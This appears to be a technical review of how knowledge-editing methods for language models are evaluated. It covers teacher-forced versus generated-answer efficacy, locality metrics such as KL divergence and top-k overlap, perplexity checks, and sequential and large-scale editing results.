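The results still cast doubt on scores that compare likelihoods. Gu and colleagues measured log P(new) − log P(old) on the edit prompt and found an average of 8.17 for RLEdit, which makes the new answer typically about 3,500 times as likely as the old one. That margin would easily pass *FisherEdit*'s test, yet the model chose the new answer less than half the time. With Qwen2.5 7B, UltraEdit's average was −7.28, so the old answer was typically still far more likely, yet UltraEdit scored 74% under teacher forcing.

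### Belief or another kind of output

Choosing a letter is also an output, and it depends on more than what the model has stored about the asteroid. The model has to read the options, match one to the question and produce "A" or "B". An edit made by raising the probability of the words "John Russell Hind" after a particular question may not affect that process much. A failure could therefore mean that the edit generalizes poorly to a new format, and it doesn't show that the model "believes" the old answer.

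The test's format has a large effect. Gu and colleagues tried several versions on the unedited model, which chose the new answer between 38% and 51% of the time, depending mainly on whether they offered the "unsure" option. That spread is wider than RLEdit's 8-point gain. The order of the two names made little difference, but they checked this only on the unedited model. Their template lists the old answer first, so an edited model that had come to favour "A" would appear to prefer the old answer.

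Jung and colleagues use nearly the same test, with a fourth, unrelated option, but treat it as a measure of portability. One of their experiments suggests that it measures something other than belief in a fact. GLIME trains on each new fact and also on general preference data, such as better and worse replies to a question about grey hair. Removing the preference data barely changed efficacy, which went from 83.0% to 82.6%, but cut the multiple-choice score from 63.3% to 1.4%. The preference data can't have taught the model the new facts, so it probably preserved the model's general ability to answer questions in an unfamiliar form.

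Another of their results shows that a failed multiple-choice test may reveal little. After 1,000 edits with WISE, one model repeatedly answered "Canada" to several different questions, including one about who founded the Tudor dynasty. WISE scored 0% on multiple choice in that experiment. A model in this state has no clear preference for the old answer or the new one.

Gu and colleagues also put passages before the question. When the passage supported the old answer, the share of new answers from the model edited with AlphaEdit fell from 79.4% to 5.9%, which they take as a sign of fragility. But a passage supporting the new answer raised the unedited model's share from 33.7% to 88.5%. Text in the prompt can also override knowledge from ordinary training, so being overridden doesn't distinguish edited facts.

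A broader set of tests would make a stronger case about belief than any single format. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and Dumas, 2025) combines three kinds of evidence: whether the model uses the new fact in distant contexts, such as rough numerical estimates that depend on it; whether the fact survives challenges and self-examination; and whether the model's hidden states represent it in the same way as genuine knowledge. Methods that locate and rewrite specific weights failed to implant facts deeply by these measures. Fine-tuning on many generated documents consistent with the fact often succeeded, except when the fact contradicted basic knowledge of the world. These results support Gu and colleagues' general worry with evidence that does not depend on multiple choice.

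### Bringing the old answer back

If an edit only hides the old fact, the right prompt might bring it back. Baser and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with a method called MEMENTO, which does not change the edited weights. It places 16 trainable vectors before the prompt and adjusts them until the model ranks the old answer above the new one. They trained one set of vectors on 1,000 edited facts and tested it on 1,000 others, so the vectors could not simply store the answers.

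The tests covered GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B with five locate-then-edit methods. The edits had worked by the usual standard, with efficacy between 85% and 97%. With the vectors in place, the model's top prediction returned to its pre-edit answer for 80% of the test facts. A version made of 16 ordinary text tokens, which anyone could type into a chat window, restored the pre-edit answer for 49%.

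This is partly because the effect of MEMIT's update Δ depends on the subject's key, which the added vectors change. In the MEMIT-edited models, the vectors reduced the size of Δ's contribution by 82% in GPT-2 XL, 87% in GPT-J and 64% in Llama 3, while the old weights remained in place. But the reduction was about as large for facts that did not come back, so it can't be the whole explanation.

The vectors also helped unedited models. Averaged over all settings, the judge accepted 55.1% of their answers with the vectors and 35.8% without. Some of the recovery may therefore come from a general improvement in recalling this kind of fact. Baser and colleagues caution that getting the old answer back does not prove that the old knowledge remains intact in any particular place.

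The surface compliance experiment shows that an edited model can pass the usual test and still produce the old answer under other conditions. It does not show that an ordinary user would ever see that answer. Finding the text version took 1.4 to 6.3 hours of computing per model and required a list of the old answers. Someone correcting a chief executive's name can ignore this risk, but it matters to someone editing a model to remove personal data.

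### Scoring practice in late 2026

Researchers have only partly changed how they score edits. Jung and colleagues mainly score the answers a model generates through autoregressive decoding, but they also report scores with teacher forcing. When AlphaEdit edited all the facts in a corrected version of MQuAKE one by one, it scored 91.2% with teacher forcing and 60.4% with generated answers on Llama 3.1 8B. On Qwen2.5 7B, it scored 98.6% and 20.1%.

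Part of AlphaEdit's low score of 20.1% may reflect an awkward test, since it scored 38.9% on reworded prompts. Jung and colleagues taught each fact as an unfinished sentence, such as "jazz was created in the country of", but tested it inside a question-and-answer template. The reworded prompts were questions, which probably fitted the template better.

Ren and colleagues likewise have every method generate its answers, with a limit of 50 tokens for ordinary models and 1,024 for reasoning models. Jung and colleagues stop at 16 tokens. The limit matters under a rule that accepts any output containing the target, because a longer output has more chances to include it.

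*FisherEdit*, from October 2026, still counts an edit as successful when the new answer is more likely than the old one. On 975 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, its method scored 99.90% and AlphaEdit 99.79%, a difference of a single edit. On Qwen2.5 7B, AlphaEdit scored 100%, whereas Jung and colleagues reported that it changed about one in five facts in the same model. The two studies also used different datasets and editing batch sizes, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of scoring.

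## Scoring whether other knowledge stayed the same

An edit that produces the new answer may also have changed other answers. Most studies check for this with one of two locality scores, which Liu and colleagues examine in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* In their example, an edit changes Watts Humphrey's institution from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A man called Mike also works at the Illinois institute, and the edit should not change where the model places him.

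The reference score compares the edited model's answer with the dataset's answer. The strict form requires the model to answer "Where does Mike work?" with exactly "Illinois Institute of Technology". The looser form uses teacher forcing and gives credit for each token of that answer that the model predicts. The preference score requires only that the model give "Illinois Institute of Technology" a higher probability than "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".

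A model can pass the preference test even though its answer has changed. Suppose the unedited model gave the Illinois institute a probability of 60%. After the edit, it gives Illinois 8%, Massachusetts 6% and Carnegie Mellon University 70%. Its most likely answer for Mike is now Carnegie Mellon, but it passes because Illinois is still more probable than Massachusetts.

### How an unedited model scores

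An unedited model has lost no knowledge, so a good locality metric should give it a perfect score. Liu and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B with 2,000 locality questions from ZsRE and did the same for CounterFact. GPT-5 nano judged whether each answer meant the same as the dataset's answer. The looser metric in the table is token match under teacher forcing for ZsRE and preference for CounterFact.

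| Questions | Share of dataset | Exact match | Looser score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE, model agrees with the dataset | 33% | 0.5% | 40.6% |
| ZsRE, model disagrees | 67% | 0.0% | 37.6% |
| CounterFact, model agrees | 51% | 35.7% | 97.6% |
| CounterFact, model disagrees | 49% | 0.0% | 81.2% |

Before any editing, Llama 3's answers differed from the reference answers on two thirds of the ZsRE questions. A mismatch on those questions after an edit therefore doesn't show that the edit destroyed knowledge.

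Exact matching again rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the expected one, such as the abbreviation "MIT". It accepted only 0.5% of the ZsRE answers that the judge had found correct. The form of the prompt probably contributes to this, because ZsRE prompts are questions, which a chat model tends to answer in a full sentence, while CounterFact prompts are unfinished sentences that the answer alone completes.

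Teacher forcing has a different fault, which is that it gives the model credit for completing familiar phrases. Once the program has supplied "Massachusetts", the model can predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. So token match was 37.6% on questions the model got wrong, only three points lower than on those it got right. The preference score has a similar weakness, since the model passed 81.2% of the CounterFact tests where its own answer disagreed with the dataset.

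### Comparing the model with its earlier self

Liu and colleagues propose leaving out the reference answer and comparing the model's output before and after the edit. At the last token of an unrelated question, the program records the probability of every possible next token in both models. It then computes the KL divergence between the two distributions, where *P* is the probability before the edit and *P*\* the probability after it:

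KL = Σ P(w) log( P(w) / P\*(w) ).

The sum runs over every token *w* in the vocabulary. It is zero if nothing has changed and has no upper limit, so a value such as 0.4 is hard to interpret on its own. They therefore add a measure based on ranking. If *S*ₖ is the set of the *k* most probable next tokens, then

overlap = |Sₖ(before) ∩ Sₖ(after)| / k.

An overlap of 80% with *k* = 10 means that eight of the ten leading tokens are still among the top ten.

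An invented example shows how the measures behave. The prompt "The iPod is made by" has only three possible answers, and two different edits have changed the model's probabilities for them.

| | Before | After edit A | After edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 70% | 50% | 95% |
| Sony | 20% | 10% | 4% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 40% | 1% |
| KL divergence | – | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Overlap, k = 1 | – | 100% | 100% |
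| Overlap, k = 2 | – | 50% | 100% |

For edit A, the divergence is 0.7 log(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.1) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4), which is 0.236 + 0.139 − 0.139 = 0.236. The edit would pass on the preference score because Apple is still ahead of Microsoft, even though Microsoft's probability has quadrupled. The overlap of the top two answers reveals the change, because Microsoft has replaced Sony.

### Do the new measures follow the size of the disturbance?

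To compare the scores, Liu and colleagues needed edits that disturbed other knowledge to known degrees. They wrote 2,000 facts at once with MEMIT and varied λ, the setting that controls how strongly the method protects old keys, from a hundredth to a hundred times its usual value. For each setting, they measured how much the edited layers' outputs changed for other keys. They then checked whether each score ranked the five edited models and the unedited one by how much these outputs had changed.

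The table gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. The paper leaves out the signs, so the minus signs here were worked out from its scores. A minus sign means that the locality score tended to improve as the disturbance grew.

| Model and dataset | Exact match | Looser score | KL divergence | Overlap, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, CounterFact | −0.20 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
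| Llama 3 8B, ZsRE | −0.73 | −0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 0.41 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 XL, ZsRE | −0.70 | −0.07 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CounterFact | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ZsRE | −0.33 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

The reference score is least reliable on ZsRE. In Llama 3, token match rose from 38.5% before editing to 43.4% at the usual λ, so 2,000 edits appeared to improve the model's unrelated knowledge. The edits probably trained the model to reply with only a name, which is the format of the dataset's reference answers.

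The preference score, used on CounterFact, ranked the models almost perfectly. Its main fault in Llama 3 is its narrow range. From the weakest to the strongest protection, it rose only from 87.1% to 89.7%, while the top-token overlap rose from 74% to 95%. At the usual λ, the preference score was less than two points below the unedited model's, but the most probable next token had changed on 23% of the prompts. The preference score varied more in the other models, falling by 9 points in GPT-2 XL and 17 in Qwen.

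The perfect correlations of the new measures are weaker evidence than they appear. Six models form 15 pairs, and five of them include the unedited model, which has a divergence of zero and an overlap of 100% by definition. Also, λ directly limits how much a layer's output changes for other keys, so any measure of changed output should vary with λ, whether or not the model has lost knowledge. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of this protection does not uniquely determine locality.

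They also compared ten editing methods, and the results give a more practical reason to prefer the new measures. On ZsRE with Llama 3, AdaEdit had the best token match, at 48.0%, but kept the same top token on only 13.8% of the questions, so a user who chose by token match would have picked one of the methods that changed the model most. AlphaEdit also beat MEMIT on token match, 45.3% to 43.3%, but kept the same top token on only 32.6% of the questions, compared with MEMIT's 46.0%.

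As with the older scores, a failed edit can have a high overlap. With Qwen on CounterFact, WISE kept the same top token on 99.4% of the prompts, but its efficacy was 13.8%, almost the same as the unedited model's.

### When a shift does no harm

A model's output distribution can change without the model losing any knowledge. In the iPod example, edit A moved the model towards Microsoft and edit B made it more certain of the right answer, but edit B had the larger KL divergence. Someone who compared the two edits by KL divergence alone would wrongly choose edit A.

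Liu and colleagues address this only in part. They define locality as similarity between the model's behaviour before and after the edit, so every change counts against the edit, even a correction. One limitation they mention is that the last token does not capture "alternative valid continuations". The overlap measure does ignore changes in confidence, and it gives edit B a perfect score.

Like exact matching, though, the new measure treats a rewording as an error. If the model used to begin its answer with "The" and now begins with "Hugo", for the actor Hugo Weaving, the top token has changed but the knowledge may be the same. This probably happened often in the ZsRE test, if the edits did teach the model to reply with bare names. Liu and colleagues used a judge to compare the unedited model's answers with the references, but not to compare full answers before and after editing. That second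 comparison would show how many of the shifts changed an answer's meaning.

The overlap also ignores order within the top *k*. If Apple and Microsoft swapped places among the ten most likely tokens, the overlap for *k* = 10 would still be 100%, so it needs to be read together with the result for *k* = 1.

*Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a narrower measure, knowledge distortion, which compares probabilities only across the possible objects of one subject and relation. This excludes shifts in probability between words such as "The" and "It", but someone has to list the objects first.

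Jeong and colleagues measured KL divergence at every position in the prompt and the answer. After 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the divergence at the answer positions of unrelated prompts was 10.1 for ordinary fine-tuning, 4.8 for AlphaEdit and 1.1 for KLOD. KLOD's loss includes KL terms, which give it an advantage on this measure, although they apply only to the edit prompts.

Other papers have begun to use the new measures. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports both KL divergence and top-*k* overlap in an appendix, but uses the usual score in its main table.

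### Mentioning the edited fact first

All of these measures depend on which prompts the tester chooses. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) showed how much this choice matters by placing the edited fact before each neighbourhood prompt, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is", where the right continuation is still "French". They also introduced KL divergence as a locality measure for such prompts, three years before Liu's study.

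They were looking for what they call "loud facts". In their example, after an edit moves the Louvre to Rome, the model completes "Obama was born in" with "Rome" if the text has mentioned the Louvre. Related words such as "Vatican" also become more likely, which the preference score can't detect because it compares only two answers.

These are the preference scores for GPT-J after single edits.

| Model | Ordinary neighbourhood prompts | With the edited fact in front |
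|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |

The unedited model lost 20 points, possibly because models tend to repeat words they have just read, so only losses beyond those 20 points can count against an edit. ROME lost 46 points and MEMIT 42. Constrained fine-tuning lost 25, which moved it from a tie with ROME for last place to first among the edited models. This test detects only damage that appears when the text mentions the edited subject.

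### Perplexity on a few sentences

Neighbourhood prompts can also fail to reveal that an edit has ruined the whole model. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* describes two edits to GPT-2 XL for which the locality score was the opposite of what it should have been. The last column gives accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question, so guessing scores 50%.

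| Edit | Locality | Perplexity | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of Motion, from Apple to Microsoft | 1 | 6,275 | 54.6% |
| Headquarters of Vanderbilt University, from Nashville to Toronto | 0 | 68 | 70.8% |

The first edit destroyed the model but received the maximum locality score, while the second failed the locality test but barely changed perplexity or the PIQA score. Averages over many edits hide such cases. Single ROME edits caused collapse on at most 85 CounterFact records per model, or about 0.4%.

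Running a set of benchmarks after every edit would catch a collapse but takes too long, so the same study proposes measuring perplexity on a small sample of ordinary text. Its smallest sample, ME-PPL-50, has 50 English sentences from sources such as books, Wikipedia and web pages. The researchers damaged each of three models to 23 different degrees and found that benchmark scores fell as perplexity rose. They count a perplexity above 1,000 as a collapse. The KnowledgeDebugger tool from Benz and colleagues computes perplexity on the same 50 sentences.

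The perplexity threshold of 1,000 catches only severely damaged models. In one of the study's experiments, edits with MEMIT raised Llama 2's perplexity from 37 to just 100, but its accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, fell from 18.6% to 1.2%. Testers should therefore compare perplexity with its value before the edit instead of relying on a fixed limit.

Unchanged perplexity does not guarantee that a model's other knowledge stayed the same. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) describes changes to model weights that were not fact edits. The most damaging change raised perplexity by only 0.22 but lowered reasoning scores by 27.4 points on average. Perplexity averages over every token in a text, and most tokens are easy to predict without reasoning or knowledge of particular facts. Perplexity would therefore barely change if an edit also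 caused the model to attribute the iPod to Microsoft.

### General benchmarks

Benchmarks test skills that perplexity may not capture, but they can miss the loss of individual facts. Jeong and colleagues averaged scores on five benchmarks, covering school mathematics, general knowledge, open questions, sentiment and translation. After 3,000 CounterFact edits with UltraEdit, Llama 3 8B's average fell from 62.1 to 60.8, but only 6.4% of its predictions on prompts unrelated to the edits were the same as before.

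A user who looked only at the benchmarks would conclude that the edits did almost no harm. Benchmarks cover many subjects, so they contain few questions close to any particular edit. They are more useful for detecting the gradual loss of ability that many successive edits can cause.

### Plots of hidden-state drift

Some studies also compare the model's hidden states before and after editing. Fang and colleagues recorded these states for 1,000 factual prompts before and after 2,000 edits, and reduced each one from thousands of numbers to a point on a two-dimensional plot. With AlphaEdit, the two sets of points overlapped in all three models they tested. *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) made the same kind of plot for Llama 3 8B after 3,000 edits and found that AlphaEdit had shifted the states markedly. The extra thousand edits may account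 for the difference, but the two results show that a single plot without a visible shift is weak evidence that other knowledge stayed the same.

Reducing the states to two dimensions also loses information. The usual programs, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed to keep neighbouring points together but don't reliably preserve longer distances, so the gap between two clouds can't be used as a measurement. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) includes a UMAP plot in which the states stay close to their original positions after editing with UltraEdit. Jeong and colleagues found that only 6.4% of predictions stayed the same after editing with that method. The two studies used different set-ups, but clouds can clearly overlap even when many answers have changed.

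*FisherEdit* avoids the reduction by measuring distances directly. For each edit, it plots how far the hidden state of the edit prompt moved against the average movement for ten neighbourhood prompts. In Olmo 3 7B, its method moved the neighbourhood prompts' hidden states less than AlphaEdit did at layer 4, the first edited layer. The difference was smaller at layer 8, where the comparison is noisier because edits to earlier layers have already changed the input. Distance still doesn't show whether a movement matters, since a large one may leave the answer unchanged and a small one can be enough to make the model rank Microsoft above Apple.

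## Applying many edits one after another

In single editing, a researcher makes one change, tests it and starts again from a fresh copy of the model. In batch editing, an algorithm writes many facts in one update. Sequential editing applies each edit, or each batch, to a model that earlier edits have changed. Anyone who corrects a deployed model as they find errors edits sequentially, unless they reapply all the corrections to the original weights each time.

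### How the updates add up

Suppose an algorithm edits the same matrix *n* times. The final matrix is

Wₙ = W₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ.

If the first edit gave the key *k*₁ exactly the value *v*₁, the layer now returns

Wₙk₁ = v₁ + Δ₂k₁ + … + Δₙk₁.

Each later edit, though meant for another subject, also shifts the values of facts edited earlier. Suppose each of 999 later edits shifts the first fact's value by 1% of the change the first edit made. If the shifts point in random directions, they partly cancel and add up to about √999 × 1%, or 32%, of the original change. If they all point the same way, they add up to about ten times the original change. In either case, a test after a single edit would find almost nothing wrong.

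ROME's formula does little to prevent this. Its matrix *C* is computed only from a sample of Wikipedia text, so it protects an earlier edit only as far as the edited subject's key resembles the keys in that sample. With MEMIT, changes to lower layers also alter the keys that reach the higher ones. After a second batch, an earlier subject's key at layer 8 may differ from the one the first batch used.

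In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues used FT-M to teach 1,000 ZsRE facts to Llama 3 8B, finishing each fact before starting the next. They then tested the facts in five groups of 200. The model had forgotten more of the older facts, with success rates of 51%, 71%, 76%, 86% and 96% from the oldest group to the newest.

### A thousand corrections under realistic scoring

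Yang and colleagues, who built QAEdit, tested sequential editing on 1,000 questions that all their models had answered wrongly. They edited one fact at a time, then had the final model generate answers and an LLM judge grade them. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B next to the scores for single edits, which come from a larger set of questions.

| Method | Efficacy, single edits | Efficacy after 1,000 edits | Locality after 1,000 edits |
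|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 61.1% | 53.1% | 7.2% |
| WISE | 21.6% | 19.5% | 18.4% |
| GRACE | 1.2% | 1.5% | 100% |
| MEMIT | 55.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| ROME | 58.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEND | 33.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

FT-M averaged 40.5% over three models. Yang and colleagues report an average of 9.3% for the other methods, but their table gives that figure only if FT-M is included. Without it, the average is just under 3%. On Llama 3 8B, FT-M got 23% of the edits right but kept only 0.4% of the unrelated answers. Conventional scoring with teacher forcing would have hidden much of this poor performance, since it gave WISE 80% and FT-M 97% on Llama 2.

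MEMIT did best when it wrote all the facts in one batch and got sharply worse as the batches got smaller, whereas FT-M did best with one fact at a time and got worse with larger batches. Yang and colleagues suggest that MEMIT handles batches better because it searches for each fact's new value separately before combining the values, while FT-M lowers the average loss of a batch and can leave individual facts unlearned. Neither method reached 30% on 1,000 edits to Llama 3 at any batch size.

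They also split 100 questions into five batches of 20 and used MEMIT to write the batches into the model one after another. Success on the first batch started high and fell sharply as later batches were added. The later batches also had lower success right after they were written, so the model was both losing old edits and becoming harder to edit.

### Damage to the use of documents

A model can retain its edits and still get worse in ways the usual scores don't measure. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, studied how edited models treat documents about unedited facts. This matters because many systems put retrieved documents in the prompt, and the model then has to choose between a document and its own memory.

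Anand made 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5 7B and tested it on 174 facts about other subjects, all of which the unedited model knew well. Each question came with a passage that agreed with the model's memory, reported a genuine update, made a false claim, or made a false claim with an appeal to authority. For each question *q* and passage *c*, Anand computed

M = log P(other answer | q, c) − log P(remembered answer | q, c).

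A large positive *M* means the model firmly prefers the other answer, and a large negative *M* means it firmly keeps its own. A useful model should be right more often when it is firm, so that a system can decline to answer when *M* is close to zero. To test this, Anand sorted the decisions by firmness, measured the error rate among the firmest 10%, 20% and so on, and took the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means firmness is a worse guide to being right.

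The edits came from MEMIT, AlphaEdit and a gently tuned LoRA, which trains small added matrices. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so guessing scores about 0.25. The last column comes from a separate test with retrieved documents.

| Change to the model | MMLU | Perplexity | Rise in error area | Accuracy with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6275 | 9.80 | 0 | 0.592 |
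| Random noise, same size as an edit | 0.6250 | 9.90 | 0.005 | – |
| Gentle LoRA | 0.6275 | 28.96 | 0.107 | 0.471 |
| MEMIT | 0.6050 | 11.49 | 0.102 | 0.454 |
| Strongest random noise | 0.3725 | 25.97 | 0.088 | – |
| AlphaEdit | 0.2750 | 30.70 | 0.164 | 0.029 |

After the gentle LoRA edits, the model's MMLU score was unchanged, but the error rate among the firmest quarter of its decisions had risen from 22% to 34%. Anand concludes that editing damages this judgement specifically, rather than just making the model worse overall.

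The evidence for that is stronger for MEMIT than for LoRA. MEMIT barely changed perplexity or MMLU, yet it did more harm than noise strong enough to sharply lower the MMLU score. LoRA tripled perplexity, and noise that raised perplexity by a similar amount did about four fifths as much harm. The reported MMLU scores are all multiples of 0.0025, which suggests a sample of 400 questions, too few to rule out a small loss.

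In another control, Anand trained a more aggressive version of LoRA on mismatched answers, so that it learned no coherent facts. After 100 edits, this narrowed the spread of *M* as much as real edits did, so Anand treats the aggressive version's result as an effect of fine-tuning. The control was no longer informative at 1,000 edits, so it can't show whether the same applies to the gentle version.

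For the retrieval test, Anand built a collection with a correct, an outdated and a misleading document for every question, plus 600 unrelated ones. The retriever picked three documents per question once, and every model got the same three. If all 174 questions counted, the drop from 0.592 to 0.471 means 82 right answers instead of 103. The retriever returned all three competing documents for every question, which would rarely happen in ordinary use, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about a typical system. *M* also doesn't reliably show which answers to distrust. It helped predict which questions the LoRA model would fail on, but the unedited model's confidence was a better predictor for MEMIT.

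The size of the effect also varied. When Anand made the same 1,000 LoRA edits to Mistral 7B in three different orders, the error area rose by 0.047, 0.090 and 0.149. Both models tested have about 7 billion weights, and nobody has run the test on a much larger one.

In the same study, three of five combinations of model and method fell to chance on MMLU after 1,000 edits, a simpler result that may matter more to someone choosing a method. The three were AlphaEdit on Qwen, MEMIT on Mistral and the aggressive LoRA on Mistral. Edit success stayed at 1.00 throughout, and locality on neighbourhood prompts looked normal. Anand describes the usual definition of edit success as a comparison between two candidate answers, which a ruined model can still pass.

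The five combinations appear to leave out the gentle LoRA, which Anand ran on both models. Anand also cut the text sample used by MEMIT and AlphaEdit from 100,000 to 20,000, which may have weakened their protection of old knowledge. But Jeong and colleagues also found that AlphaEdit failed on the same Qwen model, with 0% efficacy after 3,000 CounterFact edits.

### Editing a fact again, and undoing an edit

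Some facts change more than once, and some edits turn out to be mistakes. In their study of surface compliance, Gu and colleagues wrote 1,000 facts into Llama 3 8B, then a false answer to each of the same questions, then the original facts again. After each round they gave the model the multiple-choice test and counted how often it chose the answer just written.

| Method | Round 1: facts | Round 2: false answers | Round 3: same facts again |
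|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 79.4% | 56.6% | 56.8% |
| RLEdit | 41.9% | 8.4% | 27.8% |
| UltraEdit | 37.3% | 8.0% | 34.2% |

The second round has a different target, so it is fairer to compare the first and third. AlphaEdit lost more than 22 points between those two rounds. RLEdit ended below the unedited model, which chose the right answer 33.7% of the time. Gu and colleagues conclude that repeated changes leave residues in the weights that make memory less reversible.

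The experiment doesn't show that editing the same facts again caused the harm. By the third round the model had received 3,000 edits, and 3,000 edits to different facts might have done as much harm. A comparison with a model edited that way would settle this.

It also tests only one way of undoing an edit, which is to edit again. Anyone who kept a copy of the original weights can reload them and recover the original model exactly. Saving the changes themselves works nearly as well. Anand saved MEMIT's changes to each of its five layers, reloaded the base model and added back different combinations of them. Each layer's change had almost no effect alone, and leaving out any one removed about half the effect on *M*. ROME's change takes especially little space to save, because it is a column times a row and can be stored as two lists of numbers.

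Restoring an earlier copy of the model also removes every good edit made since. Subtracting one old update is more selective, but the algorithm computed the later updates with that one in place, so the result may differ from a model that never had it. It is probably safest to keep the original weights and the full list of edits, then reapply the edits to those weights without the mistaken one.

### Editors built for long sequences

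Several newer methods are meant for thousands of edits or more. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, report two million. For each fact, their program records the hidden state in the edited layer and the gradient for the new answer. It standardises both, using a mean and spread that it updates as edits accumulate, and computes

Δ = (HᵀH + I)⁻¹HᵀV.

The rows of *H* are the hidden states, and the rows of *V* are the desired changes, built from the standardised gradients. The method is fast because it doesn't search for a new value. It depends on the running averages, and when the researchers froze them, average efficacy over 20,000 edits fell from 84% to 1%.

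UltraEdit's efficacy on Llama 3 8B was 83.5% after two million edits, compared with 85.7% after 20,000. But the score is based on an exact match of the answer's tokens, and Gu and colleagues, some of whom also developed UltraEdit, list UltraEdit's own evaluation among those that used teacher forcing. When they tested UltraEdit for surface compliance, its score dropped by about a third without teacher forcing. UltraEdit's own tests of general ability also stopped at 20,000 edits.

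*Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025) introduces RLEdit, which trains its editing network by reinforcement learning. On ZsRE, the paper reports 89% efficacy for Llama 3 8B and 71% for Mistral 7B, where AlphaEdit, ROME and MEMIT all scored 0%. These scores also came from teacher forcing.

To compare these methods on equal terms, Yang and colleagues reran them with 3,000 ZsRE facts and scored the answers the models generated. LocFT-BF is their own version of fine-tuning.

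| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LocFT-BF | 99.0% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| RLEdit | 66.7% | 26.1% | 54.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| UltraEdit | 34.9% | 40.4% | 40.1% |
| MEMIT | 26.2% | 24.3% | 39.6% |
| WISE | 4.2% | 15.9% | 7.7% |

LocFT-BF, RLEdit and UltraEdit were tested with up to 100,000 facts. With RLEdit and UltraEdit, general ability declined sharply beyond 20,000 edits. The UltraEdit paper had tested general ability only up to that number.

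GLIME, from Jung and colleagues, takes edits strictly one at a time. Alongside each new fact and its general preference data, it trains on three earlier facts from a store. It also removes from the gradient *G* the part that lies along directions used by past edits:

G̃ = G(I − BBᵀ),

where the columns of *B* are those directions. On Llama 3.1 8B, its efficacy on generated answers fell from 83.0% to 65.7% without the earlier facts, to 80.0% without the projection, and to 15.8% without the projection, the earlier facts and the preference data. Relearning old facts therefore mattered more than keeping new updates out of their way. Jung and colleagues also ran 5,000 ZsRE edits, in which AlphaEdit's scores dropped sharply after about 3,000 while GLIME's held up much better.

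### Training on the whole list

LocFT-BF gets near-perfect scores because it cycles through the whole set of facts during training, so no fact is older than the rest. In the test with five groups of 200 facts, every group scored between 97% and 99% with this method. Such training is closer to one large batch edit than to sequential editing, which gives LocFT-BF an advantage over methods that receive the facts in order.

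For facts that arrive over time, Yang and colleagues propose adding them to the list and retraining on all of it, either after each new fact or after collecting a few. Their method took about 0.27 seconds per fact for 3,000 ZsRE facts on Llama 3, or about 14 minutes in total. If the time grows in proportion to the list, retraining after each of 3,000 arrivals would take two weeks of computing, while retraining after every hundred would take under four hours. Retraining in batches seems practical for anyone who doesn't need each correction to take effect at once.

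The largest test put 100,000 ZsRE facts into Qwen2.5 72B. Efficacy was 99.8% and generalization was 57.6%, again measured on generated answers. The average score on general benchmarks fell from 64.8 to 62.5. This is one of the few editing results on a model with far more than 12 billion weights.

Yang and colleagues did not report locality, however. When Jeong and colleagues ran LocFT-BF with 3,000 facts on Llama 3, scoring by teacher forcing, the model kept 51% of its predictions on unrelated prompts in ZsRE and under 2% in CounterFact. After the CounterFact edits, Yang and colleagues found almost no change in the average score on general-ability benchmarks (57.3 to 57.1), while Jeong and colleagues saw it fall from 62.1 to 41.9. Neither study explains the difference, so anyone who adopts the method should measure locality and general ability on their own model.

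### Half a million real updates

WikiBigEdit, the collection of changes to Wikidata, is a harder test than the false facts in CounterFact because its questions arrive in eight successive periods. Thede and colleagues found that WISE did not collapse early, as ROME and MEMIT did, but its accuracy on Llama 2 7B fell to that of the unedited model within 10,000 edits. They compared the editing methods with LoRA, trained on each period in turn, and with retrieval from a store of the new questions and answers. The table gives Llama 2's average accuracy over the eight periods.

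| Method | Updated facts | Rewordings | Multi-hop questions | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 49.9% | 47.7% | 43.9% | 48.6% |
| LoRA | 63.1% | 56.5% | 43.7% | 46.1% |
| LoRA with merging | 67.4% | 62.0% | 50.3% | 58.4% |
| Retrieval | 96.2% | 84.9% | 51.1% | 56.3% |

Thede and colleagues report these scores simply as accuracy. By this measure, the unedited model gets half the updated facts right, yet they class 82% of the questions as unsolved. The measure therefore probably gives credit for partly correct answers, as token matching under teacher forcing does. The differences between methods are more informative than the absolute scores.

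After each period, merging averages the weights of the old model and the newly trained one in a ratio of three to one. This slowed learning at first, but after about 100,000 updates merging overtook plain LoRA, which gradually lost its gains. Even so, merging raised accuracy on the updated facts by only 17 points.

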